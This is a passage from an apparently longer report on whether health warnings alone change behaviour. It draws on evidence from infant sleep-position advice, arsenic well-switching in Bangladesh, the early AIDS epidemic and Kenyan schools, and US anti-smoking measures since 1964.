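The decision rule introduced earlier helps explain why advice was enough for most parents. At the American SIDS rates of the early 1980s, putting a baby to sleep on its back instead of its stomach lowered its chance of dying by roughly 1 in 1,000. A reduction of that size was too small to make the hypothetical furniture restorer pay $40 a year for a safer solvent. But for parents the harm was the death of their child, and the precaution took no money or extra time, so even a parent who only half believed the warning had good reason to follow it.

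The advice also specified one act, which parents could perform that night without equipment or training. New parents hear such advice from doctors and nurses as they form their habits, and first-time parents have no old habit to break. No industry profited from front sleeping or advertised it. A law could have added little for parents who were already willing, and the police could not have seen how a baby slept at home.

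This argument has two limits. First, back sleeping costs no money but has drawbacks. Babies tend to sleep longer on their fronts, which a tired parent may value highly, and flattened heads became more common in Finland as back sleeping spread. Second, the example of nurses and grandmothers also influenced parents, so information probably explains only part of the change in behaviour.

The American message later became harder to follow. According to the Georgia Department of Public Health, the Academy dropped the side position from its advice in 2005 and extended that advice to the whole sleep environment in 2011. It now advises parents to use a firm, flat surface that the baby doesn't share with anyone, without blankets, pillows or soft toys. Each step is simple, but following all of them is harder for an exhausted parent than turning a baby over. Progress had stalled before these changes,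 so the longer list cannot have caused the initial stall. The remaining deaths may be harder to prevent.

### Infant deaths and the American campaign since 2020

The combined rate of sudden unexpected infant deaths rose from 92.9 per 100,000 births in 2020 to 100.9 in 2022. The number of deaths then seems to have fallen, from about 3,700 in 2022 to about 3,400 in 2024. Many parents still do not follow even the original advice. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that one American mother in five does not put her baby to sleep on its back.

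Riehle-Colarusso and colleagues examined 4,861 infant deaths from 2020 to 2024 and found unsafe sleep factors in at least 73%. According to CNN's *Changing the way you put your baby to bed* (2026), 78% of the deaths involved soft bedding, 59% a shared surface, and 46% a baby found on its stomach or side. Without the same figures for healthy babies, these percentages do not show how much each factor raised the risk.

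Lack of equipment does not explain every case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, such deaths rose from nine in 2020 to 23 in 2024, and officials say most of the families had a safe place for the baby to sleep. CBS News' *Rates of sudden unexpected infant death increasing in Allegheny County, officials say* (2026) reports that the county has responded with messages on buses, billboards and radio.

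The national campaign, now called Safe to Sleep, has lost much of its support. On 1 April 2025 the Trump administration closed the NICHD communications office that ran it. Belkoura (2025) reported a month later that the government had cancelled its participation, while the National Institutes of Health, NICHD's parent agency, said it had made no final decision. The office had distributed millions of publications a year, according to MPR News' *NIH cuts baby 'Safe to Sleep' team. Here's what parents should know* (2025), and a charity that worked on the campaign said it could not afford to replace them. In October 2026 the campaign's website still offered materials and named NICHD as its leader.

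The cuts may or may not lead to more deaths. Ryan Light, a family doctor, told WTKR, a Virginia television station, that he expected no effect on patients because back sleeping had become standard medical advice. He may be right about families who see a doctor regularly, but new parents need the information every year, and some of them get it from leaflets or relatives. The closure cannot have caused the rise between 2020 and 2022, which came before it, and the registry's figures end in 2024.

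### Arsenic in Bangladeshi wells

In Bangladesh, the safe action was free but took time. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the government and aid agencies paid for an estimated 8.6 million shallow tubewells, narrow pipes that draw up groundwater, so that families could stop drinking from contaminated ponds. In the mid-1990s it emerged that much of the well water contained natural arsenic, which people cannot see or taste and which can cause cancer after decades of exposure.

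Arsenic levels vary greatly over short distances. Van Geen and colleagues (2002), in *Promotion of well-switching to mitigate the current arsenic crisis in Bangladesh*, measured between 5 and 860 micrograms per litre in the wells of Araihazar, a district near the capital. About 48% of the wells were below the national limit of 50, and nearly 90% of people lived within 100 metres of a safe one. For most families with an unsafe well, the alternative was a neighbour's well.

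Madajewicz and colleagues (2007), in *Can information alone change behavior?*, studied a door-to-door campaign that told households in this area how much arsenic their well contained. Learning that their well was unsafe made households 37 percentage points more likely to switch to another within a year. Those that switched spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before.

Madajewicz and colleagues interpret the 37 points as an effect of the information because arsenic levels bore no relation to household characteristics. Arsenic was in effect distributed at random, so families with safe wells show what the others would have done if they had not been told their wells were unsafe. The argument is strongest for neighbours, because safe wells in this area tend to be in richer villages. The difference disappears when researchers compare households in villages of similar income.

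The campaign would not have worked without the individual test results. Madajewicz and colleagues found that newspapers and broadcasters could spread general facts about arsenic as well as the campaign did, and more cheaply, but that people did not change wells unless they knew the level in their own. *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication* (2013) describes an experiment in which every household learned its well's arsenic level and whether the well passed the national standard. Some villages were also told that less arsenic is always safer, even below the limit, but this did not increase switching.

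A larger survey of the same area, covering 6,500 households, found even more switching (Opar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2007). Among users of unsafe wells, 65% had changed their source, compared with 15% of users of safe wells. Information alone does not explain this 50-percentage-point gap, because the programme had also installed 50 deep community wells, mainly where families had few safe wells nearby. Many people also switched to new, untested wells and may have gained nothing.

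Distance to the nearest safe well influenced who switched. In a later programme of community wells in Bangladesh, use of a new well fell by about 10 percentage points for each extra minute's walk. Regular contact with researchers probably mattered too. In 76 nearby villages that had received only the national testing campaign, about 27% had switched after two years. When Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues returned in 2008, most of those who had switched had not gone back, and further switching had doubled the share who had switched (*Evolution of households' responses to the groundwater arsenic crisis in Bangladesh*, 2014).

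### Did leaving the wells do harm?

A change in behaviour helps only if the new behaviour is safer. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, argue that the arsenic campaign killed children. Shallow wells stand next to the house, and their water is usually free of the bacteria that cause diarrhoea. Families who walk further for water store it for longer, and dirty hands and cups can contaminate it in storage. Some families go back to using ponds.

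They tested this with records of 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007 in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district in the south. Within each village, they compared families whose nearest well contained arsenic with families whose nearest well did not, before and after the national testing campaign. Child mortality was almost the same in the two groups until 1999, but afterwards it was 46% higher in the families the campaign had urged to switch.

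Whether abandoning contaminated wells did more good than harm depends on how deadly the arsenic was. Argos and colleagues (2010) followed more than 10,000 adults in Araihazar and attributed about a fifth of all deaths over nine years to it. Buchmann and colleagues reply that this study exaggerated the danger because it did not allow for the greater wealth of villages with clean wells. They found no measurable effect of arsenic on life expectancy in their own data. But arsenic cancers take decades to appear, so a study of deaths up to 2007 could miss many of them. The finding on child deaths does not depend on this dispute, though it comes from a working paper on a single district, where nearly everyone with a contaminated well had stopped drinking from it by 2009.

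Child deaths increased most where deep tubewells, which reach cleaner water, were far away. There was no measurable increase among families with enough deep tubewells within 400 metres. This suggests that much of the harm came from urging people to stop using their wells before they had a clean source nearby.

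## Warnings carried by peers: behaviour change in the early AIDS epidemic

In the early 1980s many gay men in American and British cities changed their behaviour in response to a warning that was much harder to follow than the advice to lay babies on their backs. AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981, is a condition in which the immune system fails and infections that a healthy body would resist can kill. It is caused by HIV, a virus that spreads through sex and blood and from mother to baby. No blood test for the virus was licensed until 1985, and effective treatment came only in the mid-1990s. In the meantime men could protect themselves only by having fewer partners, giving up some sexual acts or using condoms.

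Among gay and bisexual men in San Francisco, high-risk practices became at least 60% less common within a few years. If half of the men had engaged in them at the start, that would be a fall of at least 30 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the average campaign on sexual behaviour.

### How the news spread

In England and Wales, new HIV infections among gay men seem to have fallen before the government began its national campaign in 1986. Hilliard, Jenkins and colleagues (2007) expected to find that newspapers had already told men how to protect themselves. For *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes*, they read 50 articles that eight national papers published between April and June 1983, when coverage first became heavy. Forty-five named gay men as a group at risk, but only seven said explicitly that sex transmitted the disease. Six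 suggested having fewer partners, and none gave any other advice on safer sex.

The gay press was not much clearer at first. In November 1981 *Gay News*, a national paper, played down the danger in an article headed "Gay cancer or mass media scare?" The following September *Capital Gay* gave its front page to a letter from an American tourist, who wrote that a sexually transmitted virus was probably to blame and asked the paper to alert its readers. *Gay News* did not unequivocally advise readers to have fewer partners until February 1984.

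Hilliard and colleagues conclude that much of the message must have passed by word of mouth. Some British men who travelled regularly to the United States brought back news of people dying of strange cancers. In April 1983 the BBC broadcast a documentary, *Killer in the Village*, which *Capital Gay* described as the main topic of conversation in London's gay pubs and clubs. About 200 people attended a seminar on the disease the next month. The Terrence Higgins Trust, a charity founded to raise money for AIDS research, began education work in 1984. By then men in Britain were also seeing other gay men die.

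This explanation rests largely on ruling out others, since nobody recorded what men said to each other in pubs. The infection figures are also estimates with wide margins of error. But men attending London clinics did report far fewer partners in 1985 than in 1982, so there was a real change to explain. Hilliard and colleagues argue that new knowledge may be almost enough by itself to change behaviour when people badly want to avoid a risk and are able to. That probably overstates the role of information, because friends who discuss a danger also convey what they approve and disapprove of.

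American cities had more organised channels. Volunteers in New York founded Gay Men's Health Crisis in 1982 to support the sick and answer questions about the disease. In 1983 two gay New Yorkers, Richard Berkowitz and Michael Callen, published *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic*, a pamphlet that explained which acts were risky and recommended condoms. According to the CDC, the American Association of Physicians for Human Rights and many local groups also distributed advice widely. The San Francisco AIDS Foundation bought advertisements, mainly in gay newspapers, that discouraged specific acts.

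Gay men writing for other gay men could name those acts plainly, and readers had less reason to suspect them of disapproving of homosexuality. Peers could also change norms for sexual behaviour, which officials could not observe. A man's partner knows whether he uses a condom, and once partners expect condoms, a man who refuses risks rejection.

The government also played some part. CDC notes that between 1983 and 1985 the US Public Health Service advised people at high risk to reduce their number of partners. It also notes that San Francisco's health department ran an extensive programme with the AIDS Foundation, so in that city, at least, peers and officials were working together by the mid-1980s.

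### What men reported and what clinics recorded

The best-known early survey casts doubt on the information deficit model. McKusick, Horstman and Coates (1985) questioned 655 men in November 1983 for *AIDS and sexual behavior reported by gay men in San Francisco*. They deliberately included men who went to bathhouses (clubs where men met for sex) and gay bars, men who went to neither, and men in couples. Each man described his sexual behaviour in the previous month and in the same month a year earlier.

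Men in the bathhouse group went about as often as before and met about as many partners there. Outside that group, men who were single or in open relationships reported substantially less high-risk sex. Most of the men knew the health guidelines well, but this knowledge was unrelated to their behaviour. Their behaviour was related to whether they knew someone in the advanced stages of AIDS. It was also related to whether they used sex to relieve tension or to express their identity as gay men, which gives some idea of what they would have had to give up to follow the advice.

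The guidelines may still have been necessary for the men who changed their behaviour, even though knowledge shared by nearly everyone cannot explain why some acted and others didn't. The finding about dying friends also has more than one possible explanation, because the survey was observational and men who knew someone with advanced AIDS may have differed in age or social circle from those who did not.

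CDC's *Self-Reported Behavioral Change Among Gay and Bisexual Men* describes two later telephone surveys of a random sample of gay and bisexual men in the city. Interviewers spoke to 500 men in August 1984 and reinterviewed 301 of them in April 1985. Between the surveys, the AIDS Foundation used the first results to plan its advertisements. The share of men who were celibate, were monogamous or limited unsafe sex to a steady partner rose from 69% to 81%. CDC did not attribute the change to the advertisements, because men were hearing about AIDS from too many sources at once.

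All these figures depend on what men told interviewers. Gonorrhoea rates are a useful check on those answers, because symptoms usually appear soon after infection and clinics count the cases. Cases of rectal and throat gonorrhoea among men in Manhattan fell by 59% between 1980 and 1983. *Decreasing Incidence of Gonorrhea in Homosexually Active Men* (Handsfield, 1985) reported that gonorrhoea in the Seattle area fell by 57% among gay men between 1982 and 1984, compared with 20% among heterosexual men and women.

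The heterosexual figures serve as a rough counterfactual. If gay men had followed the same trend, they would have had 80 cases in 1984 for every 100 in 1982. They had 43, 46% fewer than expected. Better treatment or a change in reporting could explain the gap only if it affected gay men much more than heterosexuals.

### Why fewer partners did not always mean less risk

Handsfield warned against reading too much into his figures. He argued that changes in behaviour that greatly reduce gonorrhoea may not reduce the risk of exposure to the AIDS virus by as much. One reason is that HIV was becoming more common as men became more careful.

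If a man has 20 partners in a year, met at random from a population in which 5% of men carry the virus, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If he has cut down to five partners a few years later, but half of the men he might meet are now infected, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. He is more likely to have an infected partner even though he has reduced his number of partners by three-quarters.

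Among patients of a San Francisco clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, the share with antibodies to HIV rose from 4.5% in 1978 to 73.1% in 1985, according to CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985*. Researchers retested 60 men who had been free of the virus in 1984, on average 14 months after their previous sample. Nine had become infected. Five of those nine had reduced their number of partners in the meantime, and two had had sex with only one steady partner.

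The same study shows that visible harm can come too late to be a good warning. Of 31 men who already carried the virus when they enrolled between 1978 and 1980, only two had developed AIDS by the end of 1984. Because the disease takes years to appear, the virus had spread widely before many men had seen a friend die of AIDS.

### Did infections fall because so few men were left to infect?

The strongest evidence on infection comes from the San Francisco Men's Health Study, which recruited 1,034 single men aged 25 to 54 from the part of the city where the epidemic was most severe. It used probability sampling, which gives each eligible person a known chance of selection. *Sexual practices and risk of infection by the human immunodeficiency virus* (Winkelstein, Lyman and colleagues, 1987) reports that 48.5% of the gay and bisexual participants were already infected when they joined, between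 June 1984 and January 1985.

The next table shows the course of the epidemic in this sample, as reported in *The San Francisco Men's Health Study* (Winkelstein, Samuel and colleagues, 1987). The 1982 figures are estimates because recruitment began in 1984.

| Period | Share of gay and bisexual men infected | Uninfected men who caught the virus, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 1984 | Rose from 22.8% to 48.6% | 18.4% |
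| First half of 1985 | About 50% | 5.4% |
| Second half of 1985 | About 50% | 3.1% |
| First half of 1986 | About 50% | 4.2% |

A sceptic might say that the epidemic was simply running out of people to infect. With half the men already carrying the virus, the number of new infections would fall even if nobody changed. But the last column counts infections only among men who were still uninfected, so a shortage of such men does not automatically lower it. In a simple model, an uninfected man's yearly risk is roughly

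(number of risky partners) × (share of partners infected) × (chance of catching the virus from an infected partner).

The middle term averaged about 36% between 1982 and 1984 and about 50% afterwards. If nothing else had changed, the annual rate should have risen from 18.4% to about 26%, but it fell to between 3% and 5%.

A stronger sceptical argument is that men with the most partners tended to catch the virus first, so those still uninfected in 1985 were probably more cautious from the start. Their infection rate would have been below 26% even without any change in behaviour, which probably explains part of the fall. Over the same period, however, Winkelstein and colleagues measured declines of 60% or more in the practices that spread the virus. In the simple model, a 60% decline lowers the expected rate from 26% to about 10%. Behaviour change could therefore account for most of the difference,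 and the remaining several points could reflect the men's greater caution or errors in the model.

Later results fit this reading. Winkelstein, Wiley and colleagues (1988) found in *The San Francisco Men's Health Study* that the annual infection rate fell by 88%, from 5.9% in early 1985 to 0.7% in late 1987, while risky practices fell by about 80%. The share of men infected had already levelled off, so the two declines are easier to compare than in the earlier period. The men may have understated their risks to interviewers, and taking part in a study of AIDS may have made them more careful. But blood tests do not depend on what the men told interviewers, and *Sexual Seroadaptation* reports that rectal gonorrhoea in the city fell alongside HIV infections and risky acts.

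The change in behaviour was therefore real and prevented infections, but it came too late for about half of the men in the sample. It is much less certain how much of the change the information produced by itself, because no comparable group of gay men received it without also encountering funerals, volunteers and new expectations from their partners.

### The relapse of the 1990s

Some of the change did not last. CDC's *Increases in Unsafe Sex and Rectal Gonorrhea* draws on 21,857 questionnaires that volunteers from the Stop AIDS Project, a community organisation in San Francisco, collected from men in streets, bars and clubs between 1994 and 1997. Among men who had had anal sex in the previous six months, the share who did not always use condoms rose from 30.4% to 39.2%. The men surveyed may not have represented the whole community, but clinics recorded a similar trend. Rectal gonorrhoea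 fell from 42 to 20 cases per 100,000 men between 1990 and 1993, then rose from 21 to 38 between 1994 and 1997.

CDC suggested that better treatment had made men less afraid. New antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV, were turning a usually fatal disease into one that doctors could manage, and deaths from AIDS were falling. Under the decision rule, condoms now prevented a smaller harm, but the drawbacks of using them had not changed. On this account, men who became less careful were responding to a real reduction in the danger, although many underestimated the danger that remained. Of the men who had unprotected sex with more than one partner in 1997, 68% did not know whether all their partners were infected.

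The survey could not test this explanation, and other evidence complicates it. CDC reported that gonorrhoea among gay men in the Seattle area had already risen in 1989, years before the new drugs. *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of HAART on HIV transmission* (Jiang, Su and Borné, 2020) found no association between starting antiretroviral treatment and having unprotected sex. But that result concerns men who take the drugs, and the worry in San Francisco was also about uninfected men who had heard that the drugs worked. Fatigue may also have contributed, since safer sex requires a new decision each time, for as long as the epidemic lasts.

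The relapse into riskier behaviour also offset most of the benefit of antiretroviral drugs, an effect that is easy to miss in the infection figures. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2003) described a study of young gay men between 1994 and 1999. The drugs alone may have reduced the risk of transmission by 60%, but men were taking more risks at the same time, and new infections stayed roughly level.

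This suggests that fear from witnessing deaths can start a change in behaviour but is a poor way to maintain it, because successful prevention and treatment remove the deaths that caused the fear. Men who came of age in the 1990s had seen less of the early epidemic, and the largest rise in unprotected sex with several partners was among those aged 25 or under. Even so, about 61% of the men surveyed in 1997 who had anal sex said they always used condoms, so habits and norms from the 1980s had not disappeared.

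### Uganda's decline and a trial in Kenya

Uganda is often cited as an example of a similar change on a national scale. The share of adults with HIV fell by more than half during the 1990s, from one of the highest levels in the world. The government had spoken openly about AIDS since the 1980s and urged people to stay faithful to one partner. Churches, local leaders and families of the sick spread the message further.

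Researchers dispute how much of the fall in the share of Ugandans with HIV came from fewer casual partners, later first sex or condoms. Deaths also contributed, because the share falls whenever infected people die faster than others catch the virus. The fall is therefore weaker evidence of behaviour change than San Francisco's figures, which came from tracking new infections in the same men. Uganda's government, churches and families also all acted at once, so we cannot tell what information would have done alone.

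*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information* (Dupas, 2011) reports a randomised trial of two kinds of teaching in 328 primary schools in western Kenya. In half of the schools, chosen at random, teachers were trained in the official AIDS curriculum, which told pupils to abstain from sex until marriage and did not mention condoms. In 71 schools, also chosen at random, a visitor spent 40 minutes with the oldest class, aged about 15. The visitor showed a short film about "sugar daddies", older men who give girls money or gifts for sex, and wrote HIV rates by age and sex on the blackboard. In the nearby city of Kisumu, 4% of boys aged 15 to 19 were infected, compared with 28% of men aged 25 to 29 and 32% of men in their thirties.

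Before the visit, only 29% of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to be infected than teenage boys. Over the following year, 5.4% of girls in schools without the visit became pregnant or had a baby. The visit lowered this figure by 1.5 percentage points, or 28%, though the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to no effect. The ages of the fathers support the estimate. Among the girls who became pregnant or had a baby, the share whose partner was more than five years older was about 22 points lower in schools with the visit, although this comparison covers only 134 girls.

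The official teaching had no measurable effect on pregnancies, even though pupils of trained teachers scored higher on tests of HIV knowledge. Dupas concludes that teenagers respond more to information about which partners are risky than to advice to abstain. The visit suggested an alternative, a boyfriend of the girl's own age, whereas the curriculum offered none. Boys in the visited schools reported more sexual activity, as one would expect if girls had switched to them.

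The trial does not fully separate the effect of the message's content from other differences between the programmes. A visitor with a film may hold a class's attention better than its usual teachers, and the two programmes ran a year apart. Pregnancy is also an imperfect measure of HIV risk, and a somewhat unfair one for a curriculum that discouraged sex before marriage but gave girls no reason to delay marriage or children. Dupas could not measure HIV because infections at that age were too rare for the study to detect a difference.

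The information may also have moved some of the danger to other girls. In the visited schools, girls one year below the class that heard the talk seem to have had children with older men more often than similar girls elsewhere. Dupas suggests that men whom the informed girls turned down may have approached younger girls instead, which would be less likely if every class received the same information.

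## Smoking after 1964: news, taxes, advertising rules and changed norms

Giving up cigarettes is much harder than laying a baby on its back. Nicotine is addictive, the worst harm usually comes decades after the first cigarette, and tobacco companies spent heavily to keep their customers. Yet cigarette consumption in the United States fell by more than 70% in fifty years. *Lessons for addressing obesity from the history of tobacco control* (Warner, 2004) puts the 1963 peak at about 4,200 cigarettes per adult, while the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) puts it at about 4,400. The figures below for 1966, 1970 and 2012 also come from the Surgeon General's report. These averages count every adult, including those who don't smoke.

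| Year | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|
| 1963 (peak) | 4,200 to 4,400 |
| 1966 | 4,197 |
| 1970 | 3,969 |
| About 2002 | 2,000 |
| 2012 | About 1,200 |
| 2022 | Below 800 (estimate) |

The last row is an estimate from sales. The largest manufacturers sold 267.7 billion cigarettes in 2012 and 173.5 billion in 2022, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016) and a later FTC report. If consumption per adult fell by the same 35%, it was just under 800 cigarettes in 2022, and population growth would make it slightly lower.

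Most of the fall in smoking came after 1970. By then Americans had heard a great deal about the danger, but many of the laws and taxes that discourage smoking had not yet been introduced. This timing suggests that information did little by itself. However, smoking had been rising before 1964, and the table does not show how much further it would have risen without the warning.

### The 1964 report

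Americans had reacted to a warning before 1964. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton", an article on new research linking smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and again in 1954, the first two-year decline since the Great Depression, according to Warner. It then rose to its record high in 1963.

In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General and the government's chief spokesman on public health, set up a committee to review the evidence on smoking. He chose its ten members from a list of about 150 scientists and doctors, and excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. The tobacco industry's trade body, medical associations and government agencies could all strike names from the list, so the industry could not easily dismiss the committee as biased.

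The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and that the more limited evidence on women pointed the same way. It called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not specify any. Terry presented the report to about 200 reporters on Saturday 11 January 1964, when the stock market was closed and the Sunday newspapers still had space to fill.

Cigarette sales dropped at once. Time reported that leading distributors had sold 8% to 10% fewer that January than a year before. Cigarette tax receipts fell 14% in Illinois, and several manufacturers cut their factories to three or four days a week. Sales usually slump after Christmas, but R. J. Reynolds, one of the largest companies, admitted that this drop was "more than normal". The Treasury expected sales to rebound within months.

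The Treasury was largely right. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter in an official review of the 25 years after the 1964 report, summarises more than a dozen statistical studies of events such as that report. Most found that consumption fell by 3% to 8% in the year of the event. Many concluded that it soon returned to its earlier level, though some found a lasting reduction. In the Surgeon General's data, American consumption fluctuated until the early 1970s and has fallen every year since 1973.

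### Filters and manufactured doubt

The early warnings faded partly because smokers could switch to filtered cigarettes, which seemed to make quitting unnecessary. Filtered cigarettes had 1% of the market in 1952, 38% in 1957 and most of the market soon after 1960. Manufacturers advertised filters as removing the harmful parts of smoke. Kent, the most successful early filtered brand, had a filter made of asbestos.

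The same thing happened with cigarettes low in tar and nicotine. Their market share rose from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 1981, and by 1977 they accounted for half of all cigarette advertising. Smokers tend to make up for the weaker smoke by taking in more of it or smoking more cigarettes, which reduces any benefit. Health officials had encouraged the change. In 1968 a government pamphlet for people who did not want to quit advised them to choose brands with less tar and nicotine.

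Switching to low-tar cigarettes seems to satisfy the decision rule described earlier, because the smoker expects a large reduction in risk while giving up almost nothing. If the real reduction is small, the smoker has responded to the warning but gained little. Some smokers who would otherwise have quit may have switched instead, so low-tar brands could have caused deaths. By 1989 researchers had not established whether these cigarettes did more good than harm.

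The industry also worked to make the evidence look weaker. In December 1953 the heads of the major tobacco companies met and agreed on a joint strategy, with advice from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They published a "Frank Statement" in newspapers nationwide, professing concern for public health, and founded a research committee. Its first head, the scientist Clarence Cook Little, publicly questioned whether smoking caused disease. For decades the companies attacked studies that showed harm and paid for research meant to divert attention from cigarettes.

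The tobacco industry's main argument was that statistics alone could not prove cause and effect. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". Well over half thought most people would remain unconvinced until the industry admitted the danger. The wording of these doubts closely matches the industry's argument, but the survey cannot show how many smokers would have doubted the evidence without the industry's efforts, since addicted smokers have their own reasons to doubt it.

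### Did smokers already know the risk?

The economist Kip Viscusi has argued that smokers knew about the danger and even overestimated it. When surveys asked how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer, both smokers and non-smokers typically gave numbers well above the medical estimates. On this view, people who smoke have weighed the risk and accepted it, and more accurate information might lead them to smoke more.

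The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that a person can give a high percentage for the risk of smoking without understanding it. Teenagers may know that a lifetime of smoking is deadly but believe that the next cigarette will do no harm and that they will stop before any serious damage is done. They underestimate how hard it will be to quit. Many adult smokers say that they regret having started, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they made an informed choice.

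Opinion polls reported by the Surgeon General show that Americans came to accept the link between smoking and lung cancer over several decades. In 1954, 70% told Gallup pollsters that smoking was harmful, but only 41% thought it was a cause of lung cancer. When asked what harm it did, most mentioned coughs, nervousness and other minor complaints, and just 7% mentioned cancer. In a 1966 Harris poll, two years after Terry's report, 40% called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, 27% called it a minor cause and the rest were unsure. The share who accepted the link reached about 70% in the 1970s and 90% in the 1990s.

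Viscusi's view is therefore much more plausible for recent smokers than for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Even for recent smokers, his surveys do not refute Slovic's point about addiction. The 1964 report described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General's report called nicotine addictive until 1988. Most people who began smoking before then had no official warning of how hard it might be to stop.

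### Labels, free airtime and the advertising ban

Congress first responded with more information. It required every pack from 1966 to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which were much weaker than the report's conclusion. The same law barred the FTC from regulating cigarette advertising for four years. Observers at the time said the industry accepted the label in exchange for this restriction on the FTC. Warner adds that the label later gave companies a defence in court, because they could argue that every smoker had been warned.

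There is little evidence that the early labels reduced smoking. Newer labels use photographs of diseased organs, and Warner expected them to do better. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* tested one such design in a randomised trial with Marlboro smokers. Smokers given packs with graphic warnings smoked about as much as those whose packs had only text. The trial provides little evidence on whether labels deter people from starting, or what happens when every pack in a country carries them.

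The anti-smoking broadcasts of 1967 to 1970 probably had a larger effect. John Banzhaf, a consumer lawyer, asked the Federal Communications Commission to apply its Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertising. The doctrine required broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial issues. The commission agreed, and broadcasters had to donate airtime worth tens of millions of dollars for anti-smoking messages. The three main television networks showed 1,300 of these messages in 1968.

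Cigarette consumption per adult fell by 5% between 1966 and 1970. Estimates of the broadcasts' effect range from no independent effect to a reduction of 14%, partly because many states raised cigarette taxes in the same years. The statistical studies that Harris (1987) reviewed in *The 1983 Increase in the Federal Cigarette Excise Tax* all concluded that both taxes and health information reduced smoking, but their estimates of how much each contributed differed. One study found that the broadcasts cut teenage smoking by about 5% in their first year and had less effect by the second, as the novelty wore off.

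Congress's ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in January 1971. Broadcasters no longer had to balance cigarette advertisements, so most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared too, and cigarette consumption rose for a time. Hamilton estimated in 1972 that cigarette advertising had raised annual consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult, while the anti-smoking messages had reduced it by 531. If so, taking both off the air would have increased annual consumption by 436 cigarettes per adult. Other economists found that broadcast bans slightly reduced smoking, at least for a few years. None of these studies could measure the effect on children who grew up without cigarette advertisements on television.

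The companies also moved advertising to magazines, where the five largest spent $62 million in 1970 and $152 million in 1976. Major magazines in one sample cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% in the years after the ban, so a rule meant to limit cigarette promotion may also have reduced the number of warnings.

Broader advertising bans leave companies fewer other ways to promote cigarettes. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* describes a comparison of 22 wealthy countries between 1970 and 1992, which found that comprehensive bans had a strong effect on consumption and partial bans had a limited one. A later comparison of 52 countries found that both kinds reduced smoking.

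### What a 10% price rise does

Until the 1980s many public health experts thought that taxes would do little, because addicted smokers would pay whatever they had to. They also preferred to appeal to smokers' concern for their own health. Economists showed that higher prices do reduce smoking, and they express the size of the response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in consumption that follows a 1% rise in price:

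change in consumption (%) = elasticity × change in price (%).

Most American estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes lie between −0.3 and −0.5, according to the Surgeon General's *Economic Approaches*. If a town's smokers buy a million packs a year at $5 each, including $1 of tax, and the state adds 50 cents of tax that shops pass on in full, the price rises by 10%. Sales would then fall by 3% to 5%. With an elasticity of −0.4, they would fall by 4%, to 960,000 packs, but the state's tax revenue would still rise from $1 million to $1.44 million, which helps to explain why politicians like the policy.

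The federal tax had been 8 cents a pack since 1951, and Congress doubled it in January 1983. Harris found that the companies raised their own prices as well. He suggests that the date of the tax rise, which everyone knew in advance, helped them coordinate their increases without an explicit agreement. After allowing for inflation, the price of a pack rose by 36% between 1981 and 1986, and consumption per adult fell by 15%. The elasticities above imply a fall of roughly 11% to 18%.

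Harris concludes that higher prices were probably the main cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because health worries and smoking restrictions were spreading at the same time. Cigarettes had become cheaper in real terms over the previous decade, which would normally have increased consumption per adult. It did not rise, so something else must have been making people less willing to smoke.

Price alone also cannot explain the whole decline since 1963. If smokers responded to large price increases in the same proportion as to small ones, a fall from 4,200 to 1,200 cigarettes would require the real price to rise about twelvefold, even with an elasticity of −0.5. Smokers may respond more strongly over many years than these estimates assume, but the gap between that rise and the actual one is very large.

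### How second-hand smoke became a reason for law

In the early 1960s most American officials regarded smoking as a private matter. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, said in 1962 that the federal government should not tell citizens to stop. As long as smoking seemed to harm only smokers, officials usually informed them of the harm and let them decide. Smoke that other people had to breathe gave officials a reason to do more than inform.

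The first restrictions on smoking in public places came before strong evidence that second-hand smoke was dangerous. In 1971 Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a ban on smoking in restaurants, theatres and other enclosed public places. His 1972 report found that smoke could raise carbon monoxide in a room to high levels, but described the risk to non-smokers' health as unknown. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975. Local groups campaigned for a right to clean air, borrowing the language of the civil rights movement.

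In a 1970 survey, more than three-quarters of people who had never smoked already found it annoying to be near a smoker. A 1978 study for the tobacco industry concluded that the non-smokers' rights movement was the greatest threat to the industry.

In 1981 Hirayama, a Japanese researcher, published the first major study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. He reported a higher risk among people who lived with heavy smokers. Tobacco companies arranged critical letters to the journal that published the study and paid for newspaper advertisements against it. In 1986 three official reviews, including the Surgeon General's, concluded that second-hand smoke could cause cancer. The Surgeon General also found that separate smoking and non-smoking sections in the same room did not fully protect non-smokers, which undermined the compromise many restaurants and offices had adopted.

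The number of American communities with laws against smoking in public places almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988, and on almost all domestic flights two years later. The evidence gave lawmakers a stronger reason to pass such laws, though it did not start the movement for them, and it made partial restrictions harder to defend.

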